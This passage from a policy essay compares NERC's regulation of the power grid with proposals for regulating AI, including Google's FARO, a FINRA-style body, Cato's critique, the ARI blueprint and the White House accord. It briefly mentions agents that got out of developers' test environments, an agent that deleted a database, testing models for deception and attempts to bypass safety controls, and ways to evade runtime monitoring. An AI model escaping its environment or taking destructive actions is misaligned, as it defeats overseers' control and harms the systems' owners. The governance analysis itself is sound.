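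The narrow scope of the data-centre project probably mattered more. In an August presentation to a working group at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, NERC (2026) said it chose the few actions that would reduce the risk most and could be ready in 2026. It started with procedures, such as how a company studies a new site before connecting it, and borrowed wording from existing standards for power plants and lines. It left out technical details that were still changing or might need to differ between regions.

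NERC therefore saved time partly by postponing difficult questions. It must send FERC a plan for the second phase by March 1, 2027, and expects to write more standards that year. The eight months yielded a first set of duties, whereas the virtualization project had to rework most of the CIP family at once. Still, a partial rule may be worth having early if no rule would otherwise apply in the meantime.

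### Does industry control favour incumbents?

The long ballots raise the question of whether companies should have so much power over their own rules. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, a 2024 paper by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, argues that NERC's structure favours established companies and responds too slowly to change.

They accept that the model once worked. Most utilities were regulated monopolies that could charge customers for investments in reliability and earn a return on them. Each utility had reason to watch its neighbours because their failures could spread, and regulators knew whom to blame for a blackout. Competition weakened these incentives from the 1990s, and climate change created problems outside the industry's traditional expertise.

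Macey and colleagues cite the winter blackout of February 2021 in Texas and nearby states as part of their evidence. Texas officials put the death toll at 210 or more and the cost at $80 billion to $130 billion. NERC had described how equipment failed in a cold spell in 2014, but Texas grid operators ignored its recommendations. Macey and colleagues also argue that NERC still prefers large plants that run constantly. It gets much of its data and modelling from companies that own such plants. In its 2021 reliability report, NERC acknowledged the need for more flexible power sources but did not point to any new standards to provide them.

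NERC's board took more than five years after the report on solar losses to adopt EOP-004-5, a standard that would make companies report such events.

Their argument is weaker for security, since it mainly concerns the mix of power sources, and Wiseman had earlier written with Hari Osofsky about NERC's innovation in areas such as cybersecurity. Newer companies have also gained some influence. By 2026 the vice chair of NERC's main technical committee came from Arevon, a renewable energy company, and Google held one of the committee's seats for large customers.

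The best defence of the industry's role is that its engineers know how the equipment fails. Even Macey and colleagues consider this the strongest argument for NERC. During the drafting of CIP-014-4, some companies asked whether the standard should require them to study a three-phase fault, a short circuit that involves all three of a line's conductors and is usually the most severe kind. The drafting team knew of situations where another kind would be worse, so it let companies choose which fault to study and justify their choice. A legislator without that experience might have required the wrong study.

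First and Faugust, both FERC lawyers, add that FERC's power to order changes keeps this expertise under public control. They think the system has become more flexible over 20 years without losing that oversight.

Engineers' expertise justifies letting them draft a standard more than it justifies letting their employers vote on it. Companies do not always vote for the cheapest rule, though. Some objected to the cost of repeating the CIP-014-4 risk assessment every 36 months instead of every 60. The drafting team kept the shorter interval, and the standard still won 79% approval in its fourth ballot, but that ballot came 22 months after the first.

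### NERC tries to speed up

NERC accepts that its process is too slow. Under a 2023 change, a drafting team can skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85% approval and the text needs no further changes. EOP-004-5 qualified, but CIP-015-2 missed the threshold by less than one percentage point and went to another vote.

In February 2025 NERC's board set up a task force to plan a larger reform. Seven of its ten industry members came from utilities or utility-run organisations, and FERC's representative had no vote. A year later the board accepted the task force's unanimous recommendations. NERC plans to abolish the Standards Committee and give oversight of standards to a new group under the committee that identifies the grid's main risks. This could help urgent problems reach a drafting team sooner.

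The reform must go through a similar process. NERC took informal comments from May 18 to June 17, 2026, and then opened a 60-day formal comment period that ended on October 26, according to Texas RE (2026). Companies also vote on changes to the manual that sets the voting rules. The board expects to consider the full package in spring 2027, more than two years after it created the task force, and FERC must then approve the new rules.

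### Six months between models

AI developers release major models much more often than NERC revises a standard. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. That implies a current gap of about six months. Schedules vary among developers, and many update their models between major releases.

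At one major model every six months, the grid's timelines would compare as follows:

| Process | Time | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 alert, from draft to publication | 27 days | Usually none |
| Computational loads, from the start of drafting to filing | 8 months | 1 or 2 |
| CIP-015-2, from FERC's order to its approval | Almost 14 months | 2 or 3 |
| Virtualization, from the start of drafting to binding rules | About 12 years | About 24 |

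Only the alert takes less time than a model release, and companies can decline to follow it. A standard that described what today's models can do would probably be out of date before anyone had to comply. But new models are less of a problem for rules that do not depend on the model. For example, a refund tool that blocks any payment above $500 can keep doing so however often the supplier replaces the model that calls it.

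### Rules that last

Some grid rules have lasted much longer than the computers they govern. The CIP-002 thresholds that FERC approved in 2013 are mostly still in force, because losing a 1,500 MW plant harms the grid whatever software controls it. By contrast, the older CIP rules were written for systems that each had their own machine, and NERC had to revise them for virtualization. It stated more of the requirements as security goals so that companies could meet them with newer technology.

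Rules for AI agents differ in the same way. These examples, written for the payments company, show how a rule-maker could replace a detail that will soon change:

| Rule that would age quickly | What would make it obsolete | More durable version |
|---|---|---|
| Log every command the agent types into a terminal | The agent starts working through a browser | Record every change the agent makes to a live system, where it cannot alter the record |
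| Block messages that contain any of 40 known malicious phrases | Attackers use different words | Prevent any customer's message from triggering a refund larger than the original payment |
| Require a score of 90% on a named test | Every new model passes, including unsafe ones | Test each new model on a copy of the live system before giving it access |
| Review every agent each January | The agent gains new permissions in March | Review an agent whenever its model, tools or permissions change |

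The durable versions leave more to judgement. A company and its auditor could disagree about how closely the copy must resemble the live system, but they would have little to dispute about a score of 90%. A rule-maker could put such details in separate guidance and update it every few months. But companies could ignore advisory guidance, so the binding rule would still have to require a test good enough to find dangerous actions.

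A standard can be designed around one technology without naming it. NERC's old thresholds for reporting a loss of generation applied to any kind of plant, but NERC had chosen them with large conventional plants in mind. A rule for AI agents could also rest on an unstated assumption, such as that agents fail one at a time. The rule-maker should therefore review its thresholds whenever a serious incident falls below them, without waiting for the next scheduled revision.

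## Proposals to copy the grid's regulator for AI

Companies can ignore even a well-drafted rule for AI agents unless somebody has the authority to enforce it. The United States has no body with powers over AI like those NERC has over the power grid. Christopher Covino, a cybersecurity policy specialist, proposed creating one in 2024, and Google did the same in June 2026. Both proposals name NERC as a model.

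### A regulator for developers

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, while CrowdStrike seemed likely to escape legal liability. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Covino warned that US AI policy was also heading towards holding the users of a technology responsible but not its makers. A Senate roadmap published in May 2024 encouraged rules for deployers, the organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, but had no comparable recommendations for the developers who build the models. Covino compared this to regulating drivers but not carmakers.

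Covino wanted Congress to let an industry body write and enforce standards for AI developers, with an agency overseeing the body as FERC oversees NERC. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, a group through which leading developers already coordinate on safety. Covino did not specify the penalties or whether the standards would still apply once customers were using a model.

The case for this design was partly political. The original version of a California bill, SB 1047, would have created a state division to regulate AI developers, but the bill changed substantially after the industry opposed it. Covino expected Republicans to block anything similar in Congress. But Republicans had sponsored a bill, with industry support, to let a non-government body write cybersecurity standards for water utilities. Covino thought AI developers would prefer no regulation at all but might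 eventually accept self-regulation as preferable to government regulation. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a framework for federal regulation.

Covino proposes a regulator modeled on NERC, but it would bind AI developers rather than the companies that use their models. NERC regulates the companies on its register, which are the drivers in Covino's comparison, and has no authority over most of their software suppliers. It would therefore have struggled to prevent the failure that prompted the article, a bad update from a supplier. A regulator for developers could require them to announce model changes, which would help both the utility whose alarm-sorting model changed overnight and the payments company. It would not decide what the payments company's agents may do.

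### Google's proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) lists NERC first among its examples of industry-funded bodies that regulate under government supervision. It proposes a similar body, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), for the most capable AI models. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee the FARO, whose board would combine independent directors with industry representatives.

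Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model could be defined as one trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Google considers that number a poor measure of risk and wants the FARO or NIST to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

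The checks would work like this:

1. Each developer publishes a safety framework, which sets risk thresholds and explains how the company will respond when a model reaches them.
2. An independent auditor checks once a year whether the developer followed its framework.
3. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer attests to the FARO that it followed the framework and tested the model appropriately.
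4. Once the FARO has technical standards, it could require auditors to check the models against those too.

Until the fourth step, auditors would hold each developer to promises it had written itself. Power companies had similar freedom in 2008, and many reported that they had no critical assets.

The audits would also be narrower than NERC's. A Regional Entity's auditors ask for full lists and choose their own samples, whereas Google would give auditors predefined sets of documents, partly to protect trade secrets. A developer could respond to the findings and plan fixes before the auditor finished the report. The report would then go to the FARO confidentially.

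It is unclear how much of Google's proposal would be compulsory. Google says the bodies it wants to copy write and enforce binding rules. But Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "independent, voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The white paper sets no penalties for a developer that breaks its framework. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, identifies enforcement as the least developed part of all such proposals.

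### The stockbrokers' regulator as a model

Less than three weeks after Google announced its paper, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan based on a different regulator. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Industry would probably provide most of the money.

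The body Hassabis proposed would test models for deception and attempts to bypass their safety controls, which both matter for agents. Developers would also work with it to address critical weaknesses found after release. In July, Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

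FINRA and NERC are both supervised self-regulators, but they work differently. The details about FINRA come from Thomas's article and an earlier one, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

| | NERC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must belong | About 1,800 companies that own, operate or use the grid | More than 3,000 brokerage firms, which cannot trade securities otherwise |
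| Industry's formal influence | Companies vote on each standard | Industry holds 10 board seats, against 12 for public members |
| Government's power over the rules | FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order one on a given subject | The SEC can also add, change or delete rules itself |
| When rules take effect | After FERC approves them | Minor ones on publication, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them |
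| Main sanctions | Fines and required repairs | Fines, repayment of customers, suspensions and permanent bans |

A ban makes more sense for a stockbroker than for a power company, because a broker's customers can go elsewhere, while a city can't quickly switch to another grid. AI developers are closer to brokers in this respect. The payments company, for example, could switch to another model after testing it.

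The agency's power to write rules matters most when the industry body produces weak ones. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* (Moot) describes nine orders from March 2010 that showed FERC's deep dissatisfaction with how NERC developed standards. Later that year, FERC confirmed that NERC must respond to its directives but may propose another solution (Morgan Lewis, 2010). Thomas would give an AI supervisor the powers of both agencies. The supervisor could order a rule by a deadline, as FERC can, and write its own if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one.

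### Which proposals would reach an agent at work

| | Covino | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it would bind | AI developers | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models, including foreign and open ones |
| Who would write the rules | An industry body, with an agency's approval | The FARO, though developers would start with their own frameworks | A standards body under federal oversight |
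| What would be voluntary | Nothing, if Congress acted | The audits, as Walker describes them | Review before release, at first |
| Who could punish | The industry body | Not specified | Not specified, but a model that failed could eventually not enter the US market |
| Agents in use | Not specified | Little beyond the annual audit of the developer | Critical weaknesses found after release |

These proposals would regulate the company that made the model, while the CIP standards regulate the company that operates the critical system. Suppose a model passes every test, and the payments company then lets its server agent change any setting on the live servers without a gateway. One bad change stops card payments for an hour. None of these proposals would have made anyone responsible for questioning that permission.

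Thomas would go somewhat further by having examiners audit how developers monitor their models after release, and by requiring safety tests even for models meant for a developer's internal use. This could cover a developer's own agents, including the kind that got out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments, but customers would still set their own permissions.

### Too many powers in one private body

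The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that frontier AI poses real risks that existing government institutions cannot evaluate well. But it objects to giving one private body so many ways to control the industry. A FINRA for AI might write the tests, approve the auditors, inspect developers, judge disputes, certify models, suspend releases and impose fines. A single decision could keep a company from selling a product that cost it billions of dollars. Cato predicts that Congress and the courts would demand close government supervision of any body with that much power.

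The securities industry provides the precedent. In 1934 Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. In a more recent case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the decision.

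According to Cato, a private body under light supervision exercises public power without enough accountability, but heavy supervision subjects the industry to the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

FERC took 20 months to approve the virtualization standards, but it approved the wider network-monitoring standard less than eight weeks after NERC's board adopted it. Government approval can therefore be quick when a change is narrow and uncontested. A new test for a dangerous AI capability might be narrow, but developers with billions at stake would probably contest it.

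Cato would instead create several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in the subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, would set minimum requirements for all of them. The government would either impose penalties and bans itself or review them before they took effect.

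Specialists might well write better tests for biological risks, but many agent failures would not belong to any one specialty. Replit's agent deleted a database without a cyberattack, and a bad setting on a payment server is just an operating error. NERC covers ordinary operations as well as security, so it has less trouble with such failures.

Thomas responds to the concern about combined powers by proposing to separate them within the organisation. One group of employees would design the tests and another would examine developers. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. These arrangements would make it harder for the same people to write a rule and punish a breach of it, although both groups would still work for one organisation.

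### What the Constitution allows

Cato's objection is also constitutional. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US government may not give a private body power over others without supervising how the body uses it. Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine partly to due process, because a company's competitors should not be able to write the rules it must obey. Courts have mostly looked at how much control an agency keeps:

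| Case | What the private body did | What the government could do | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carter Coal*, Supreme Court, 1936 | Large coal producers and miners negotiated wages and hours that bound others | It had no real control over the terms | Unconstitutional |
| *Sunshine Anthracite*, Supreme Court, 1940 | Boards of coal producers proposed prices | A commission could approve, reject or change them | Constitutional |
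| Horse racing, Fifth Circuit, 2022 | A private authority wrote safety and doping rules | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change them | Unconstitutional |
| Horse racing, Eighth Circuit, 2024 | The same authority wrote the rules | Congress had since let the FTC change them | Constitutional |
| *Consumers' Research*, Supreme Court, 2025 | A company estimated the costs of a telephone subsidy fund | The Federal Communications Commission could revise the estimates and set the charges | Constitutional |

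None of these cases involved NERC, so its legal position has to be inferred from them. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court found it sufficient that the private party's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so". NERC's standards meet that test because they need FERC's approval.

NERC is more open to a legal challenge over whether FERC has enough control of its standards. The Eighth Circuit upheld the horse-racing rules because the FTC could "abrogate, add to, and modify" them, and FERC has no such power over NERC's standards. But FERC can reject a standard that it finds unreasonable or contrary to the public interest. The FTC had no comparable power in 2022, when the Fifth Circuit objected in *National Horsemen's Benevolent v. Black* that the agency could not second-guess the substance of a rule. NERC's power to write standards would probably survive a challenge,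 though its supporters would have a stronger case if FERC could edit them.

The law on enforcement is less settled. The horse-racing authority can open investigations and impose penalties that take effect immediately, and the FTC reviews its actions only afterwards. After the 2025 decision, the Fifth Circuit found this arrangement unconstitutional, while the Sixth Circuit upheld it. Petitions from both circuits were pending at the Supreme Court in early September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

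NERC has a better argument on penalties, because under section 215 a penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, which can review it. But Regional Entities open audits without asking FERC first, and the Fifth Circuit counted the power to start investigations as part of the problem. A Supreme Court ruling against the horse-racing authority could affect both NERC and any AI regulator that copied it.

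The doctrine also limits how quickly an AI regulator could act. In April, Thomas suggested that minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately unless the supervising agency suspended them, but in July Thomas wrote that no rule may take effect without government approval. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless the agency approves a category of small updates in advance. Congress could allow that, but developers would argue about which updates were small.

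### Who should write the rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the government should set the standards. In its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical knowledge and should have "input" into the rules, but it opposes giving them "authorship". Because developers can weaken their own safety commitments at will, ARI would have a regulator set binding minimum standards, which could later become stricter but could never allow a lower margin of safety.

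ARI would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but they would never help judge the framework itself. They would be contractors under government supervision, not a "self-regulating guild", and only the government could impose binding consequences. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours but would need to petition a court to extend the order.

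This blueprint covers more uses of agents than Google's does, because it includes models that developers use internally. Developers would have to report every quarter how much of their own research AI was doing, what share of that work people had checked, and whether it arrived slowly enough for them to check it properly. The work would be arriving too fast if, for example, an engineer was approving 300 requests in ten minutes.

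Experience with the grid partly supports ARI's objection. Macey and colleagues argue that NERC's structure favours established companies, and an AI version could make this worse. Thomas expects a regulator for AI to have perhaps a dozen members. If 12 developers voted on each rule and a rule needed two-thirds support, any five could block it. NERC's voters include large customers and government bodies as well as utilities, so an AI regulator that copied the ballot would also need to include voters other than developers.

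Thomas answers that a small membership is also easier to watch, and that rivals want one another inspected. Compliance costs would deter few newcomers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to develop. Thomas would also give independent members a majority on the board and have the developers elect the industry members, so no company would be guaranteed a seat.

Thomas also argues that a government regulator would struggle to hire. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and Congress does not pay civil servants that much. ARI points to national laboratories, which have special authority over hiring and pay. A government regulator is also exposed to politics, since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. ARI's rule against lowering standards would formally restrain a lenient administration, but that administration would still decide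 how thorough its examiners were. Thomas's private board would be harder for a president to control, and for the same reason voters would have less influence over it.

### Who should pay

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), are open to a FINRA-style body but object to how the proposals would fund it. They compare the funding to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that sold bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. A board with a majority of public members may not solve this, because those members can develop conflicts of interest too.

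They would bar AI companies from funding the standards that define a safe or properly tested model, but would let them fund shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. Each company would commit funding for several years and guarantee access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

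The comparison with credit ratings fits auditors better than it fits a regulator. Bond sellers could choose among rating agencies, but AI developers could not choose among regulators if Congress created only one. They could still choose their auditors, and an auditor that wanted next year's contract would have reason to be lenient. On the grid, the Regional Entity does the audit, and the power company cannot choose a different auditor. ARI proposes passing developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting the share of an auditor's income that could come from one developer, and eventually letting the government assign some auditors.

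Thomas would instead fund the regulator by charging companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who used it. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the charge, and the supervising agency would approve the regulator's budget. No developer could then threaten to stop paying. This would not completely satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, because some of the largest sellers of computing power, including Google, also develop AI.

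In 2024, Covino anticipated concerns about industry control and asked for strong government oversight and a formal role for civil society. Covino also conceded that nobody was ready for such a regulator yet, and that the grid's regulator had taken decades to develop.

### The White House accord

By July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a frontier AI regulator that would report to the SEC. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding".

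The accord came without dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on these, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
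| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are relevant to agents. They are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An electronic security perimeter does something similar for a control centre. But a company could meet the January deadline with weak standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

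Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, another Cato article, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. Section 215 gives NERC far more force:

| | The accord | Section 215 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that chose to sign | Every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system |
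| Who sets the detailed rules | The companies | NERC, with FERC's approval |
| Who audits | An auditor that the company hires | Mostly the Regional Entity, at least every three years for the most important operators |
| Penalty for a breach | None stated | Up to $1,584,648 per violation per day |

The accord is closer to the grid's voluntary rules before 2005, when a utility could ignore what auditors found. Public promises may still have some effect, because a company that misses a published deadline will have to explain itself to customers and reporters. But in 2003, peer pressure did not get FirstEnergy to cut the trees near its power lines, even though neighbouring utilities had far more at stake than embarrassment.

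Thomas thinks only Congress can make membership in an AI regulator compulsory and its rules binding. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to let developers form a voluntary version without breaking antitrust law, and federal agencies could refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow its standards.

The administration can also act outside the accord. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. Officials lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. The government can therefore stop a model without an AI equivalent of NERC, but it has no published standard that developers can check beforehand to see what it will accept.

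## Where AI agents differ from the power grid

Covino and Google both propose copying a regulator that works partly because power plants stay where they are built and a fault at one can black out its neighbours. Neither is generally true of AI agents, and rewording the rules would not change that.

### How to test the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found many differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which inspectors cannot easily find or count. Private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its risks. Many of the researchers who considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, concluded that a direct copy would not work.

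Hatz argues that such differences matter most to someone who wants to transfer a policy directly, because that requires close similarity. A loose likeness is enough for a comparison to supply useful concepts, warn of past mistakes or make an ambitious idea seem worth discussing. Learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for software is useful too. But Hatz's search may have favoured the conclusion that the nuclear comparison is useful. It left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations about AI, so it probably missed many authors who thought the comparison worthless.

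Proposals to copy NERC, or to apply the CIP standards to agents, are direct transfers and need the stricter test. For each grid rule, one can ask what fact about the grid makes it work, whether the same is true of agents, and, if not, whether something else could replace that fact. Impact ratings pass easily because a company can find out what an agent's permissions allow, just as it can find out which equipment a computer affects. NERC's register of companies meets the test less well.

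### Too many organisations to register

FERC counted 1,492 US companies on the register in June 2025, and its cost estimates assume that only about 400 of them must follow most of the CIP standards. First and Faugust give a total above 1,800, and the register is still growing. In its *Oversight Trends Update Q1 2026* (2026), WECC expected about 150 new owners of solar, wind and battery plants in the western region alone by May 2026.

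There is no official count of organisations that run AI agents, but surveys suggest roughly how many there are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of US businesses used some kind of AI in April 2026, though most of that use does not involve agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of Canadian businesses used AI and that 28.2% of those, or about 5.4% of all businesses, used virtual agents or chatbots. The US Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, and 5.4% of that sample would be about 65,000 businesses, roughly 40 times the number on NERC's register.

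That estimate is rough because it includes chatbots, many of which only answer questions, and may leave out agents that write code or move data. The sample also covers only some US businesses. But even if only one in ten of the 65,000 ran a real agent, they would outnumber the companies on the register several times over.

AI agents far outnumber the companies on NERC's register. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its tool for managing them, between May and November. That is about 30,000 agents for every company on NERC's register, counting only one vendor's tool, though some of the agents may be idle. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the total had grown by over 30% in a quarter.

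A regulator could register companies instead of agents and start with the largest. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

NERC has also expanded its register without imposing every rule on every member. On May 15, 2026, it added a category for smaller wind, solar and battery plants, whose owners must meet only eight standards, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter June 2026* (2026). By then, NERC had notified all the plants that met its criteria, the American Public Power Association reported. It could find them because each one connects to the high-voltage grid at a known point, whereas an AI agent needs no physical connection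 that a regulator could look for. Even on the grid, smaller local sources are harder to track, and in a March letter NERC (2026) supported creating a registry for them.

### Agents that can move

Grid regulation depends on where facilities are. Texas RE (2026) quotes the federal rule that every user, owner and operator in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii must register in each region where it has facilities. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) lists 31 companies in British Columbia, but WECC only recommends them for registration, and the province's own commission decides. British Columbia has a reason to cooperate because its lines connect to its neighbours' lines. A country where someone runs an AI agent may have no comparable reason to let US auditors in.

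A company can copy an agent in minutes and run it in another country, sometimes without the developer's help. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run those models privately. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the developer of such a model often cannot monitor how people use it. A malicious user can also remove the model's safeguards, frequently with little computing power.

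One response is to regulate the few companies that many agents depend on. Ball notes that only a small number of firms build the most advanced models, so the law can keep track of them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds cloud providers, agent platforms and model marketplaces, which could check their customers' identities and keep records. Microsoft already does some of this. Its registry includes agents built with tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and Duprey reports that customers have used a related Microsoft product to audit over 7.6 billion agent actions.

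Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while people are using them, and found that commercial providers already had the underlying technology for 15. But that result assumes that whoever runs the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a government that ran the model itself and wanted to evade control. Many of them also become less effective when people run models on their own hardware. The ratings are preliminary because they draw on evidence from four vendors and a second person checked only seven of them.

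Regulating the systems that agents act on would leave fewer gaps. A card network or a hospital's records system is much harder to move than an agent, and its owner can make every agent go through a gateway, wherever the agent runs and whichever model it uses. A grid-style register could therefore work for the operators of critical systems. It would do little to stop a criminal from using an agent at home to write fraudulent emails, because most victims are individuals and small firms that the register would not include.

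### When a failure reaches other companies

Electrical faults spread, so power companies have a reason to care how their neighbours behave. But many agent failures harm only the agent's owner and its customers, and competitors may even benefit. If the payments company's server agent starts blocking valid cards, shops will move to another provider.

Whether a failure can spread depends on how the companies are linked:

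| Arrangement | What could go wrong | How similar is it to the grid? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent works only on its owner's systems | It deletes the owner's records | Not very, because the damage stays with one company |
| Many companies use the same supplier's agents | One bad update makes them all fail at once | Partly, because many companies fail together but none causes the next failure |
| Many agents use the same service | They respond to a delay in the same way and overload the service | Very |
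| One company's agent acts on messages from another's | A false order leads to a real payment and then a real delivery | Quite, although either company can cut the link |

Data centres have already caused a problem like the one in the third row on the grid by disconnecting together when the voltage dips. They can do this without communicating with one another, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) warns that the resulting drops in demand happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

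Agents could do the same to a card network. Suppose the network can handle 100,000 payments a second and normally receives 60,000, half of them from 40 companies whose agents all run on one model. The network slows down briefly, and the agents respond by sending each payment two more times. If only one company's agent did this, it would add 1,500 payments a second and cause no trouble. All 40 add 60,000, which brings the total to 120,000. The network then fails for everyone, including companies that have no agents.

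This example is hypothetical. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 is a real precedent for the second row, but it involved ordinary software. Payments companies that all depended on one network would have much the same reason as utilities to want common rules. That shared interest would make them more willing to accept a regulator, but FirstEnergy's case suggests that enforcement would still be necessary.

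The comparison therefore holds best for suppliers with many customers and for services that many agents use. It is much weaker for an agent that can damage only its owner's business, because the owner already has a reason to prevent that damage. If customers also lose money, ordinary consumer law may suit the problem better than a body like NERC.

### What counts as a failure

Grid operators agree on what they are trying to maintain. Frequency in North America should stay close to 60 hertz, voltage should stay within set limits, and customers should have power. Instruments measure all three, so a company cannot easily deny a failure.

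No instrument can measure whether a refund agent decided correctly. An $80 refund may be right or wrong depending on what the customer wrote, and two careful reviewers may disagree about it. Counting only mistaken refunds would also be misleading, because an agent that refused every request would have a perfect score.

Companies seem to have become less confident in their own tests. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% either let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review after passing automated tests, or were preparing to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July. The fall may partly reflect who answered each month, but grid operators are unlikely to change their minds that quickly about what 60 hertz means.

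Vendors are developing their own measures. Microsoft now offers one tool that continuously updates a view of each agent's risk, and another that compares spending on AI with the time saved and the estimated financial value. These may help a customer manage its agents, but a regulator would need a measure that gives the same result whichever vendor's product a company has bought.

For some services, it is easy to define a fair counterpart to lost load on the grid. If a bad setting blocks 2,000 valid payments a second for 20 minutes, the company has failed to process 2.4 million payments. A regulator could require a report whenever a company failed to process more than a million valid payments, whatever the cause. It could count exposed customer records or unrecovered money in a similar way. But there is no equivalent measure for subtly bad advice from a research assistant, because someone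 would have to repeat the research to find the mistake.

The lack of a common measure would weaken some rules more than others. NERC could not apply the N-1 criterion without knowing what frequency and voltage are acceptable. Its CIP security standards have no comparable measure of success, but auditors still apply them. An auditor can check that a company has closed a former employee's account without knowing how many attacks this has prevented, and could check an agent's permissions in the same way. But it would be hard to tell whether the rules reduce harm, which is already a weakness of the CIP standards.

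### Who pays for compliance

FERC estimates that record-keeping and reporting under the CIP standards cost about $64 million a year. For the nine standards that apply mainly to high and medium impact systems, it assumes about 600 hours of work per company, worth roughly $46,000. These figures don't include the cost of firewalls or the people who run them.

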